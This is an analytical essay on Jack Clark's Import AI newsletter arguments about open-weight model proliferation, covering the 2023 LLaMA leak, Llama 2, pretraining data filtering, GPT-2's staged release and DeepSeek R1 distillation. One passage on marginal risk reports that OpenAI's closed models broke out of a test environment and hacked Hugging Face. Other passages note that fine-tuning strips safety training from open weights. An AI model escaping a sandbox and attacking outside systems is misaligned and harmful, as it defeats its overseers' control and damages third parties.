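# Import AI on open-weight model releases and proliferation, 2023 to 2025

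## Import AI and the LLaMA leak of March 2023

Import AI is a weekly newsletter about AI research, written by Jack Clark. Clark reported on computing for The Register and Bloomberg, became policy director of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and then co-founded Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Clark describes the newsletter as trying to make a fast-moving technical field "legible" to many people. A typical item summarises a new paper, model or policy document, often with a few numbers, then gives Clark's opinion in a paragraph headed "Why this matters". Most of Clark's arguments about the spread of AI models appear in those paragraphs.

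A language model is a large file of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. A computer produces the model's text by combining the weights with a numerical version of the user's words. Anyone with the file can run the model unobserved on their own machine. They can also change it by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller dataset.

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers. Users reach the model through a website or an API, which lets their software send requests. The developer can log those requests, refuse some of them, suspend an account or withdraw the model. Anthropic sells access to closed models, which critics of Clark's position later brought up. In March 2023 its model Claude was barely on sale, and Zavrel (2023), in *Trends in AI*, could try it only through an app called Poe.

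ComplexDiscovery's *Open Weights, Open Questions* defines open-weight models as those whose weights anyone can download, examine, modify and run on infrastructure they control. A discussion under the newsletter post *AI #48* points out that "open source" has a specific meaning for software. That standard is stricter, and an open-weight model may not meet it if the developer withholds the training data and training code or attaches a licence that forbids some uses.

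### How the weights got out

On 24 February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four models with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters (a parameter is a single weight). Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) trained the models on up to 1.4 trillion tokens, or pieces of words, all from publicly available data. They reported in *LLaMA* that the 13-billion-parameter model beat GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model from 2020, on most benchmarks, and that the largest model was competitive with PaLM, Google's 540-billion-parameter model from 2022. Outsiders could not download GPT-3 or PaLM.

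In *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), Meta offered the model's weights under a noncommercial licence to researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry, who had to apply for case-by-case approval. It is unclear how strict the approval was. The Decoder cited numerous Reddit users who said Meta gave access without much questioning.

On 3 March someone posted a torrent of the weights on the forum 4chan. People downloading a torrent pass pieces of the file to one another, so there is no central server to switch off. Matthew Di Ferrante, a machine learning engineer, compared the leaked files with the official ones and told The Verge that they matched (*Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online*). According to Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, this was the first time a major technology firm's proprietary model had leaked to the public. Meta did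 not deny the leak. It said that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process" and stood by its way of sharing models.

The best account of the following hours is an interview transcript published by Shawn Presser (2023), an independent researcher. Presser started the torrent, saw that it would take more than sixteen hours, and looked through the partial files. One of them contained the personal download link that Meta had sent to the leaker, which still worked and ran at 220 megabytes a second. Presser told everyone, and Meta shut the link off within two hours. About ninety minutes after starting work, Presser had a full copy on a hosting service that doesn't charge for outgoing data. Presser thinks the link suggests that the leaker was an approved applicant, not a Meta employee.

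### The argument of issue 319

Clark wrote about the leak on 6 March in *Import AI 319* (Clark, 2023). The item includes the line "The proliferation will continue until AI policy goes through vast changes", and its argument has four steps.

The argument starts from the premise that nobody, including the developer, fully knows what a large language model can do. The more models are in circulation, the greater the chance that somebody discovers "a genuinely dangerous feature" in one that is already widely available. People who worry about this therefore come to favour controlling both the models and the computers that train them. Meta's release works against such control because it shortens the time between a capability appearing at the frontier (the most capable models of the day) and reaching what Clark called the "ungovernable open internet/ecosystem".

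For the second step, Clark used the image of rolling dice. If each person who experiments with a model has a small chance p of finding something dangerous, the chance that at least one of n people finds it is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is one in a thousand, ten experimenters have about a 1% chance between them, and a thousand have about 63%. The number of people therefore matters a lot, provided there is something to find. If the model contains nothing dangerous, the chance is zero however many people have a copy. An API also lets many people experiment, but its host may notice a bad result and can then withdraw the model. A torrent permanently removes that safeguard.

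Clark personally endorsed less of the argument than readers were told. Clark introduced it as "some thinking" in the policy and governance communities, but CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* quoted the dice sentence without that preface, as Clark's own view. On the release itself, Clark wrote "I'm not claiming this is necessarily bad per se" and expected people to do a lot of good science with LLaMA. Clark did personally claim that the delay had shortened, and complained of a "race to the bottom" from maximal control to maximal diffusion. Clark thought the cause was commercial, because Meta had found an open-access niche that set it apart from its rivals, and others would have the same incentive. Clark expected a fully open source language model next, and named Stability AI and CarperAI as likely sources.

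The claim about the delay holds up, although the leaked model, while good, was somewhat behind the best models. LLaMA came less than three years after GPT-3 and about a year after PaLM. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, Touvron and colleagues reported 63.4% for the largest LLaMA, 69.3% for PaLM and 77.4% for an OpenAI model they cited as the state of the art. A brief round of fine-tuning raised LLaMA's score to 68.9%.

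In a draft from late February, Clark offered a $100 bet that the weights would be on a torrent service in under six months. They were there before the issue came out, and Clark left the bet in with a "haha". The forecast was correct, though not very hard to make. *The LLaMA is out of the bag*, an essay about the leak, includes a comment in which one of its authors puts the number of people with access in the thousands, so it was unlikely that none of them would pass the files on.

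### "Lab leak" and laptop

In the next issue, *Import AI 320*, Clark wrote that Facebook "has given us a lab leak for AI", in which the weights get out, for whatever reason, and then spread and strangers refine them. Clark added that the effects were not yet clear, that following them would be a valuable lesson in how AI proliferates, and that readers could thank Facebook for "the upsides and downsides of this uncontrolled experiment".

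The comparison is accurate about recall, since Meta could not get LLaMA back any more than a laboratory can get back a virus. Presser's ninety minutes show how little a dead link achieves. The comparison describes spread less well. A virus copies itself and needs only a host, while weights need somebody who wants them and has the hardware and skill to use them, which was a real limit in the first days. Meta also hadn't kept LLaMA in anything like a sealed laboratory, since it was sending out download links.

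Clark's larger claim in the same issue was that once people can run models on a laptop, it is "basically 'game over' from a control-regulation perspective", and that language models seemed to have crossed that line. His evidence was a report by the programmer Simon Willison, who had run the two smaller LLaMAs on a MacBook with 64 gigabytes of memory. In *The Stable Diffusion moment for Large Language Models*, Willison (2023) explained that he used llama.cpp, a program by the developer Georgi Gerganov that rounds every weight to 4 bits. LLaMA's weights normally take 16 bits each, so the 7-billion-parameter model fills about 13.5 gigabytes. Rounding shrinks it to 4 gigabytes, and the 13-billion model to just under 8. By the same arithmetic, the 65-billion model needs a little over 32 gigabytes, which would fit on Willison's machine but on few other people's.

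Such a laptop could not do much at first. The 7-billion model scored 35.1% on MMLU, where random guessing would score 25%. It solved 10.5% of a set of short programming problems on the first attempt and 11% of a set of school mathematics problems. The 13-billion model scored 46.9% on MMLU, a little above GPT-3's 43.9%. These scores are for the full-size weights, and Willison had seen no robust comparison of the quality of the 4-bit versions. The models also could not follow instructions. They only completed text, so a user who wanted a poem had to write an opening such as "Here is a poem about pandas:" for the model to continue. Presser found that Meta's default settings made the output worse because they did nothing to stop the model from repeating itself. On a Raspberry Pi, a very cheap small computer, the 7-billion model produced one token every ten seconds.

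On 13 March, ten days after the torrent appeared, a team at Stanford released Alpaca, a version of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA fine-tuned to follow instructions. The team trained it on 52,000 examples of instructions and answers generated by an OpenAI model, at a cost of under $600. In the team's first human evaluation, Alpaca compared well with that OpenAI model. Clark had guessed in issue 320 that a ChatGPT imitation built on LLaMA would appear within a couple of months, and Presser had allowed up to two years. Alpaca was not quite equivalent to ChatGPT, but both had overestimated how hard it would be to make LLaMA follow instructions.

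So "game over" was right about one kind of control, a host's control over how its model is used. Willison, who was excited about the whole thing, conceded that companies such as OpenAI had provided "a thin layer of defence" against spam, romance scams and disinformation, which was gone once people ran models on their own hardware. Whether it was also game over for regulation is a separate question, because running a model is very different from making one, and commentators conflated the two. *Open-Source LLMs*, an essay on the security writer Bruce Schneier's site, even said that people could now "create and run" these models on a laptop. People could run and fine-tune them that way, but to train the largest LLaMA, Meta used 2,048 of Nvidia's A100 chips for about 21 days. The table's scores and chip-hours come from Touvron and colleagues, and its costs assume $2 per A100-hour, which Presser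 gave as the going rate.

| Model | MMLU score | A100 hours for the training run | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 35.1% | 82,432 | about $165,000 |
| LLaMA 13B | 46.9% | 135,168 | about $270,000 |
| LLaMA 33B | 57.8% | 530,432 | about $1.1 million |
| LLaMA 65B | 63.4% | 1,022,362 | about $2.0 million |

The full cost was higher, because Meta used those 2,048 chips for roughly five months of development, which comes to about $15 million at the same rate. A government could still monitor or license training on that scale after the leak, because thousands of chips in a data centre are hard to hide, though Clark already saw a threat to this in a startup's fine-tuning run across scattered computers. The models in the top rows would be harder to regulate, because a modest company with the skill and data could afford to train a laptop-sized model from scratch. Presser, who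 had helped to start the volunteer group EleutherAI, recalled that organising the data alone took several months.

Controls on hosting also survived, in a weakened form. Meta sent takedown requests, one user's repository on the code-sharing site GitHub went offline, and the head of Hugging Face, the main public library of AI models, warned users against uploading the weights. None of this affected the torrent, because a takedown request removes one copy at a time, and only from a host that complies. The licence also barred businesses from building on LLaMA, and Alpaca inherited the ban. These measures bind people who obey the law, so they can restrain careless companies but do little against criminals. Meta also kept full control over the release of its future models.

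The laptop argument has grown stronger since then because the models that run on laptops have become more capable. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B is excellent, but it defaults to wildly overthinking things*, ran a 17-gigabyte model from the Chinese company Alibaba on a high-end MacBook. It labelled objects in photographs, wrote working software and drove a coding agent, a program that reads and edits files by itself. Willison's main complaint was speed, at 15 to 30 tokens a second. The model Clark described in March 2023 could barely stay coherent, so losing control over its use did little harm, but the harm grows as more capable models fit on laptops.

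### The case for open access

Meta defended its release by starting from a premise Clark shared, that nobody fully understands these models. The company wrote that one reason was researchers' limited access, which had held back work on bias, toxicity and false statements. Clark's policy circles concluded from the same lack of understanding that fewer people should hold the weights, while Meta concluded that more should. An API, the obvious compromise, falls short because some questions, such as whether a model builds an internal picture of the world, require examining the weights themselves, as the comment under *The LLaMA is out of the bag* explains. That is a good argument for giving weights to researchers, though it does not by itself support giving them to everyone.

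Defenders of open models had to argue that the danger was small. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, noted that slightly weaker models such as GPT-J had been public for years amid constant warnings, and that they knew of no documented malicious use outside a research study. Students cheated and websites published bot-written filler, but closed models worked just as well for both. They thought the cost of writing lies had never been what held propagandists back. In support, they had cited a theory that scammers write implausible emails on purpose to select gullible victims, but they withdrew it when a researcher with years of fieldwork in Nigeria objected. They also acknowledged that malware written with open models would count against their argument.

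Others cared more about who would own the technology. Di Ferrante wanted open systems so that OpenAI and a few others would not become the only suppliers, and Willison called language models too important for a small group of companies to control entirely. Presser thought the gains would outweigh the harms by at least ten to one, but the only evidence in the interview is the general record of inventions like the telephone. Fortune's *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate over open or closed A.I* (2023) reported that advocates of openness also hoped the leak would push developers into building safeguards.

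Hardly anyone defended the way LLaMA had leaked. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution told CyberScoop that the model was now "in the worst place of all", still fairly closed to the public but open to every malicious actor who went looking. This complaint about half-open releases can push a company either to restrict its models further or to release them openly. Stella Biderman, the director of EleutherAI, feared that companies would share less if researchers did not respect the terms on which they shared models.

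Narayanan and Kapoor proposed that people should reconsider the risk if no reports of malicious use appeared over the next few months. This was a fairer proposal than most in this debate, but the leak was poorly suited to testing it. A torrent keeps no record of what people do with the files, and Presser could only assume that thousands had downloaded the mirror copy. A few months without such reports would also be decent evidence about spam from a model of GPT-3's class, but very little evidence about Clark's concern, the dangerous feature that somebody might one day find in a much stronger model.

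## Llama 2 and the case for and against restricting open models, 2023 to 2024

On 18 July 2023, less than five months after the LLaMA leak, Meta released the weights of its successor, Llama 2, for research and commercial use. In *Import AI 335*, Clark called it easily the most capable model with freely available weights, though still behind closed models such as GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2.

### The internet as an atmosphere

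Clark compared the internet to an atmosphere whose composition Meta had just altered. Image generators had already changed the pictures people see online, he said, and text generators had changed the writing and made bots more competent. He called this "internet climate change". Anyone with enough money for computers and the skill to use them, he argued, can now alter "the commons" for everybody, and "no one will (or can?) stop you".

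Clark's climate comparison is about consent. Someone who never downloads Llama 2 still has to deal with the spam other people write with it, and nobody asked them first. The same concern applies to closed models. ChatGPT changed the internet too, and Clark applied the comparison to everyone who deploys an AI system, which includes Anthropic. An open release is the extreme case because the developer gives up all the controls that an API provides. Clark was less gloomy than the climate language suggests. He expected "all kinds of wild and wonderful things" from Llama 2 and said only that it might enable surprising misuses, adding "I could be wrong!"

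Clark also argued that releasing a model's weights makes the range of possible misuse much broader, because people can then add to the model's abilities by fine-tuning it on any dataset they like. If that is right, a developer's safety tests before release cover only one of the many models people will run. Meta had tested Llama 2 for dangerous answers, and its policy chief, Nick Clegg, said in Axios' *Meta's double-headed Llama* that questions about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons had led to "very marginal" issues. Clegg was describing the model as Meta shipped it, and fine-tuning can remove the safeguards that a developer has trained into an open model. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that closed models have a similar problem when their developers let customers fine-tune them, though those developers restrict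 the process more.

How much the misuse broadens depends on the dataset. Someone who already has a collection of dangerous information doesn't need a model to get it, so the model adds harm only by doing things with the information that the person couldn't. Clark didn't try to estimate that added harm.

Llama 2 came with a policy that prohibited certain uses. Clark wrote that a licence "just deals with the kinds of actors that follow licenses". He expected the weights to reach torrent networks even though Meta again required people to get an authorised link.

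Meta (2023) argued that openness was safer because many outside developers could stress-test the models and help fix the flaws they found. This argument is incomplete, because outsiders can help Meta fix the next model, but copies already downloaded keep the flaws. Clegg argued instead that Llama 2 was nowhere near the frontier and was "much, much dumber" than artificial general intelligence, a defence that weakens with each better model Meta releases.

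Clark called Meta's beliefs controversial but thought it was "great" that the company had taken a strong stance, because he saw releasing the model as the best way to find out whether those beliefs were true. That was generous, since by his own account Meta was running an experiment on everybody and couldn't stop it. Neither Clark nor Meta said what result would count against openness.

Later in 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz announced grants for eight people working on open source AI. In *Import AI 339*, Clark described openness as a "wedge issue" and one front in a "culture war" within AI, with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on one side and Meta on the other. Both sides say they want a safe ecosystem, but the first seeks it through centralised control and the second through spreading models and tools as widely as possible. Clark also thought the grants would help the firm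 portray itself as a friend of the "little guy". One of the funded projects was "fine-tuning uncensored LLMs", so investors were soon paying people to do openly some of what Clark had warned about, although plenty of users who want a model that refuses less have no plans to hurt anyone.

### Leaving the dangerous knowledge out

If people can undo safeguards that a developer adds late in training, the developer could instead keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. In *Import AI 425*, Clark (2025) covered *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), which tested this approach. The team trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens, and varied only the data. A program flagged any document that contained two or more terms from a list associated with dangerous biology. In one version of the filter, a small language model then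 checked some of the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones. The strictest version dropped every flagged document, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the main training set. Filtering used less than 1% as much computation as training.

The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general knowledge. On questions used as a proxy for knowledge of biological weapons, they scored no better than chance when they couldn't compare the possible answers. They also substantially resisted attempts to train the missing knowledge back in, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. Earlier methods, which add safeguards after the main training, had consistently failed within several hundred steps.

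This narrows Clark's fine-tuning argument considerably but doesn't defeat it, since the attacker now needs a large dataset and a lot of patience. The questions tested factual knowledge rather than the ability to make anything, and the models were small and deliberately uncompetitive. They could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. Clark noted that a determined group with enough data and computing power could probably get past the filtering, and that the aim was to make this "punishingly expensive and annoying". Filtering may also be less durable in models built specifically for biology, according to *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025). *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) still ranked strict filtering as the most tamper-resistant safeguard available, but described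 the overall problem as unsolved.

Clark expected more developers to do this, and OpenAI already was. The company said it had filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge out of its new open-weight model, using filters it first built for GPT-4o (quoted in Fortune, 2025).

Data filtering also "scares" Clark because it is so easy to overdo. Hardly anyone objects to deleting data that is mostly useful for bioweapons, but Clark also asked about explosives made from things in an ordinary shop, and then about data that somebody considers "woke". His worry is about who decides what to delete. Filters are valuable because users can't easily reverse them, but that also makes a bad filter hard to undo.

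### The GPT-2 essay

In June 2024 Clark published "GPT2, Five Years On", an essay in *Import AI 375* about OpenAI's earlier attempt to hold back GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. Clark had co-written the model's 2019 announcement, *Better language models and their implications*. OpenAI feared that people would use GPT-2 to produce deceptive or abusive text in bulk, so it published only a much smaller version and withheld the full weights, the dataset and the training code.

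It then released the rest in stages:

| Month in 2019 | Parameters of the GPT-2 model released |
|---|---|
| February | 124 million |
| May | 355 million |
| August | 774 million |
| November | 1.5 billion |

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages to give people time to study each model before the next one came out. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. When it released the full model in November, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" but acknowledged that it couldn't be aware of every threat.

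The 2019 post had predicted fake news articles, online impersonation, automated abuse, and spam and phishing. Five years later, Clark concluded that all of these had happened, but mostly with much better models released much later, and that they had mattered less than expected. The most disruptive use was probably one the post hadn't listed, low-grade content produced to make money. Clark also regretted that OpenAI had run too few experiments to back up its warnings. It had compared synthetic news articles with real ones, but had run no similar test for impersonation.

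Clark also concluded that OpenAI had imagined what an "evil OpenAI" would do with GPT-2, but that in practice misuse grew once anybody could use the technology through a simple interface. His examples include ChatGPT and Claude.ai, which are closed products. This complicates the atmosphere argument of 2023, because it means closed companies did a good share of altering the atmosphere.

Clark also suspected that withholding GPT-2 had backfired by provoking people to build and release their own versions. But one of his examples was Grover, a model from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, and OpenAI reported in August 2019 that the Grover team had explicitly adopted a staged release like OpenAI's. OpenAI's caution may have provoked some people and persuaded others, and it is hard to know how many would have built such models anyway.

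Clark concluded that "a little goes a long way" in policy, and that people should push for a few ideas that are good in nearly any future and be wary of rules designed around one confident forecast. Clark was now "increasingly at odds" with proposals to license AI development, make large open models harder and more expensive to deploy, halt AI development worldwide, or create agencies that put compliance barriers in the way of deployment. Clark's main reason was that governments rarely give power back, so whatever power they get today is the minimum they will have later. Clark cited the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's apparent chilling effect on reactor construction. Clark still confidently backed only one recommendation from 2019, that governments should measure what AI systems can do and track how they spread.

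### What falling costs do to control

Clark's most concrete argument was that "you cannot control a technology" that gets cheaper as quickly as training GPT-2 did. A public estimate put the cost of that training at about $50,000 in 2019, and the same training in 2024 would cost about $250. Clark doubled both figures to be conservative, which gives a 200-fold fall from $100,000 to $500. Over 60 months, that means the cost halved about every eight months.

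This is true of GPT-2, but the cost of building the best model was rising. Kapoor and colleagues calculated that the Llama 2 models took 3.3 million hours on A100 chips, worth about $6 million at early 2024 prices. That is nearly twice the computing time of the four original LLaMA models, and 60 times Clark's generous figure for GPT-2. The same issue of the newsletter reported that the cloud company CoreWeave had borrowed $7.5 billion to expand. Few organisations can afford to train a frontier model, so a government could still regulate them.

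The example does show that control over any particular level of capability is temporary. If Llama 2's training cost also halved every eight months, it would fall from $6 million to $100,000 in just under four years. (That rate comes from rough arithmetic about one small model, so the real figure could be quite different.) Whether that delay is worthwhile depends on how people use it, and publishing the weights ends it immediately, because downloading them costs almost nothing. Clark's arithmetic is therefore a good argument against expecting permanent control, but a weak one against trying to delay access by a few years.

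This is why somebody who wants stricter rules could accept the arithmetic and still think that Clark conceded too much. By Clark's own account, OpenAI had foreseen the right kinds of misuse but got the timing and severity wrong, which could also mean that society was lucky to get extra time to prepare. Waiting for solid evidence of harm is also riskier with open weights, because nobody can recall the model once the evidence arrives. Some people still want what the essay opposed. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* (2026), Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, called on governments to arrange a pause in advanced AI development. Clark did acknowledge in the essay that if AI keeps scaling as expected, "it may be necessary to take significant regulatory actions".

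### Marginal risk

Kapoor and colleagues objected to the way people argued about open models. They wanted to know the marginal risk, meaning the risk an open model adds beyond that of closed models, web search and other existing tools. For example, an open model may give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but much of that information is already on the internet. In their view, analysts should identify the threat, the existing risk and the existing defences, then look for evidence of added risk, assess how easily society could defend against it, and state their assumptions. They applied this test to seven studies of misuse and found six incomplete.

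In their two trial assessments, they judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software vulnerabilities, which defenders can run as well. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because open image models had already caused documented harm and good defences were hard to find. The vulnerability assessment dates from February 2024 and needs redoing, given what models can do now. In July 2026 OpenAI admitted that its closed models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. According to Spyglass' *How to Lose AI in 10 Days*, Hugging Face turned to Chinese open models to help stop the attack, because security restrictions got in the way of using frontier models. This is roughly the reverse of the usual worry, which is that open models will help attackers.

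Marginal risk is the right thing to ask about, and asking about it rebuts many careless claims. But nobody can measure the marginal risk of a misuse that hasn't been thought of yet. Kapoor and colleagues say their framework doesn't cover unknown dangers, which are the ones Clark had been worried about since the leak.

### Whether Clark's two positions conflict

Clark's item on Llama 2 and the GPT-2 essay conflict less than they seem to. In 2023 Clark described a way that one company can affect everybody, but proposed no rule against it. Clark objected to several rules in 2024 without ever saying that open release was harmless. It is consistent to believe that open release can cause harm and that the proposed rules would be worse.

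In the essay, Clark asks for quantified risks and well-developed threat models before anyone builds an oversight regime. The atmosphere comparison and the fine-tuning argument include neither, so by this later standard they are reasons to measure the effects of open models but not yet reasons to restrict them. Clark had more or less treated them that way in 2023.

A later item is harder to reconcile with the essay. In *Import AI 421* (July 2025), Clark went through the research organisation MIRI's list of technical measures for halting AI development, which included tracking chips, inspecting data centres and limiting the release of powerful open-weight models. Clark didn't call for a halt, but wrote that society "should definitely have the ability" to choose one. Building that ability means giving governments a great deal of new power, and the essay had warned that they would never give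 such power back.

### The charge of self-interest

Critics have long suspected that labs warn about their technology for commercial gain. According to the essay, some people dismissed the GPT-2 announcement as "weird marketing for a trinket". Critics now usually suspect closed labs of warning about open models to get rid of cheap competitors.

In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI "czar", replied to a post by Clark by accusing Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy", meaning that it was using fear to obtain rules that suit it, as reported in Pietsch's *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (2025). In July 2026, after the Chinese company Moonshot announced a strong new model and promised to release the weights, Sacks went further and said that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted to eliminate open source competition and preserve a "duopoly".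 Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) also noted that closed labs stand to benefit from greater scrutiny of open ones.

Nearly everyone in this dispute has money at stake. Microsoft, which offers open models through its cloud service, hosts *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter in favour of open weights, on its site. Gizmodo raised the question of Sacks's ties to the industry, though Sacks and his venture firm say they have sold large parts of their AI holdings. Meta's support for openness has varied. In July 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the company must be "careful about what we choose to open-source", as Nolan (2025) reported in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*. In August 2026 Meta released an open model that runs on a personal computer, but it withheld the weights of a more powerful model and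 offered developers access to that model instead.

The 2024 essay is decent evidence against Sacks's account, at least for that year. If Anthropic had wanted rules only it could afford, it would hardly have wanted a co-founder to attack licensing and defend large open models against extra costs. The following month, Transformer reported that Anthropic opposed SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety, in its existing form, partly because it would have created a new state agency. This doesn't prove that Anthropic was disinterested, since licences and new agencies would have burdened it too.

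By 2026 Anthropic had gone further and wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out this position in a statement, where he wrote that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He added that stopping American businesses from using Chinese open models would protect US companies from competition and do nothing about criminals.

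Even so, identical tests would probably be harder for open models to pass. A tester can't undo a mistaken decision to release weights, so a careful tester would demand more evidence before allowing it. Anthropic would gain from that stricter standard, but it would also be sensible if Clark was right in 2023 about what a developer gives up by publishing the weights. Anthropic's motives don't help much in deciding whether he was right.

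## DeepSeek R1 and the claim that proliferation is guaranteed, 2025

LLaMA and Llama 2 were clearly weaker than the best closed models of their day. On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek, a Chinese company spun off from a hedge fund, released the weights of R1, which roughly matched OpenAI's o1. R1 and o1 are reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. DeepSeek let everyone read R1's written reasoning, known as the chain of thought, which OpenAI had hidden for o1.

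Nvidia's shares fell 17% a week later, and commentators asked whether American restrictions on selling chips to China had failed. In *Import AI 397* (January 2025), Clark thought people were missing the bigger point that DeepSeek had also shown how to cheaply turn other people's models into reasoning models. He concluded in the issue's headline that "DeepSeek means AI proliferation is guaranteed".

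### How DeepSeek trained R1

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, started from V3-Base, a large model that DeepSeek had already trained on ordinary text. They then went through four stages:

1. They fine-tuned V3-Base on a few thousand long chains of thought, so that its working would be readable.
2. They applied reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and the training makes its successful attempts more likely.
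3. They had the resulting model answer many questions several times over and kept only the correct answers, which gave about 600,000 worked examples. They added about 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing and translation, and fine-tuned V3-Base on the whole set.
4. They ran a second round of reinforcement learning, which also rewarded helpful and harmless answers.

The second stage did most to create the reasoning ability. For each question the model writes a group of answers, 16 in DeepSeek's runs, and a program rewards each one for having the right result in the right format. It can do this automatically because the mathematics problems have known answers and the code can be run against tests. The training then compares each answer with its group:

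advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right and score 1, and the rest score 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. Nobody has to write out a solution or judge the reasoning. If all 16 answers are right, or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from that question.

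DeepSeek also tried this stage alone, with no example chains of thought. The resulting model, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 71.0% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American high-school students. Its written reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed languages, so DeepSeek used the extra stages for R1.

Clark's summary leaves out the fourth stage, but his argument rests on the third. DeepSeek took the 800,000 examples and fine-tuned six smaller open models on them, from Alibaba's Qwen family and Meta's Llama family, with no reinforcement learning at all. This is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. (Clark's heading calls the examples "tokens". They average about 5,400 tokens each, so the whole set is over 4 billion tokens long.)

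The scores below come from Guo and colleagues, who took the o1 scores from OpenAI's reports. Each score is the percentage of problems solved on a single attempt, averaged over several tries. MATH-500 also covers competition mathematics, GPQA Diamond covers graduate-level science, and LiveCodeBench covers programming.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
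| GPT-4o (OpenAI, not a reasoning model) | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |
| o1-mini (OpenAI) | 63.6 | 90.0 | 60.0 | 53.8 |
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Distilled Qwen 7B | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Distilled Llama 8B | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Distilled Qwen 14B | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Distilled Qwen 32B | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Distilled Llama 70B | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
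| R1 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| o1 | 79.2 | 96.4 | 75.7 | 63.4 |

The 32-billion-parameter Qwen beat o1-mini on all four tests, though it learned only by imitating a stronger model's samples. DeepSeek also trained a Qwen model of that size directly with reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps, and it reached only 47.0% on AIME. So the owner of a small model gains much more from a strong model's samples than from applying reinforcement learning directly.

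### What Clark inferred

Clark concluded that anyone who wants to control AI has to control chips, electricity and the platforms on which companies serve reasoning models, so as not to leak "the really valuable stuff", meaning samples that include chains of thought. OpenAI had made such leaks harder by hiding o1's chains of thought. But anyone could download R1, generate as many samples as they liked and use them to train another model, so Clark wrote that "all these forms of control have become moot". He called this a "one-way ratchet" for AI capabilities worldwide.

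This goes further than Clark's argument about LLaMA. The 2023 leak gave people one model, which they could fine-tune with data from elsewhere, whereas R1 is also a source of data for improving other models, including ones not yet built. Clark's tone had changed too. In 2023 he compared Meta's loss of LLaMA to a lab leak, but in 2025 he offered "kudos" to DeepSeek for its boldness.

Taken literally, "all these forms of control" includes control of chips and electricity, but the argument doesn't support that. R1 makes it much less useful for OpenAI to hide its chains of thought, but it doesn't supply anyone with hardware. Even at 4 bits per weight, R1's 671 billion weights fill about 336 gigabytes, far more than the laptop that ran LLaMA could hold. The smaller distilled models do fit on a good laptop.

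Clark also wrote that the method works on "pretty much any LLM", which is too strong. The smallest distilled model beats GPT-4o at mathematics but scores only about half as high at programming. Later in the same item, Clark wrote "any other sufficiently powerful base model", which fits the results better.

The safeguards around R1 don't spread as easily as its abilities. In a revised version of the *DeepSeek-R1* paper, DeepSeek rated the bare model's safety as moderate, about level with GPT-4o, and as superior when the model was combined with a separate "risk control system". Someone running their own copy can leave that system out. DeepSeek also acknowledged that further fine-tuning could compromise the model's built-in protections, and that better reasoning makes any dangerous plan someone gets from the model more workable.

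### SYNTHETIC-1 and s1

Clark returned to the subject a month later, in *Import AI 399*. DeepSeek had released its models without the training data, but a startup called Prime Intellect soon used R1 to generate a public dataset, SYNTHETIC-1. According to Clark, it has 1.4 million examples: 777,000 math problems, 313,000 open-ended science and engineering questions, and 275,000 programming tasks. Programs checked the answers where possible, and language models judged the rest.

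Clark thought that this "proved out" his claim, and called it a compounding cycle "with some element of recursion", in which an open model improves the data, which then trains even more powerful models. SYNTHETIC-1 does prove the first step, since within weeks the public had a larger set of reasoning examples than the one DeepSeek used. But a dataset alone doesn't demonstrate the second step, which requires models that outperform the one that generated their training data. In DeepSeek's table, every distilled model scores below R1 on every test. The cycle may still be possible, because Guo and colleagues found that reinforcement learning improved the distilled models significantly further, though they left out the numbers.

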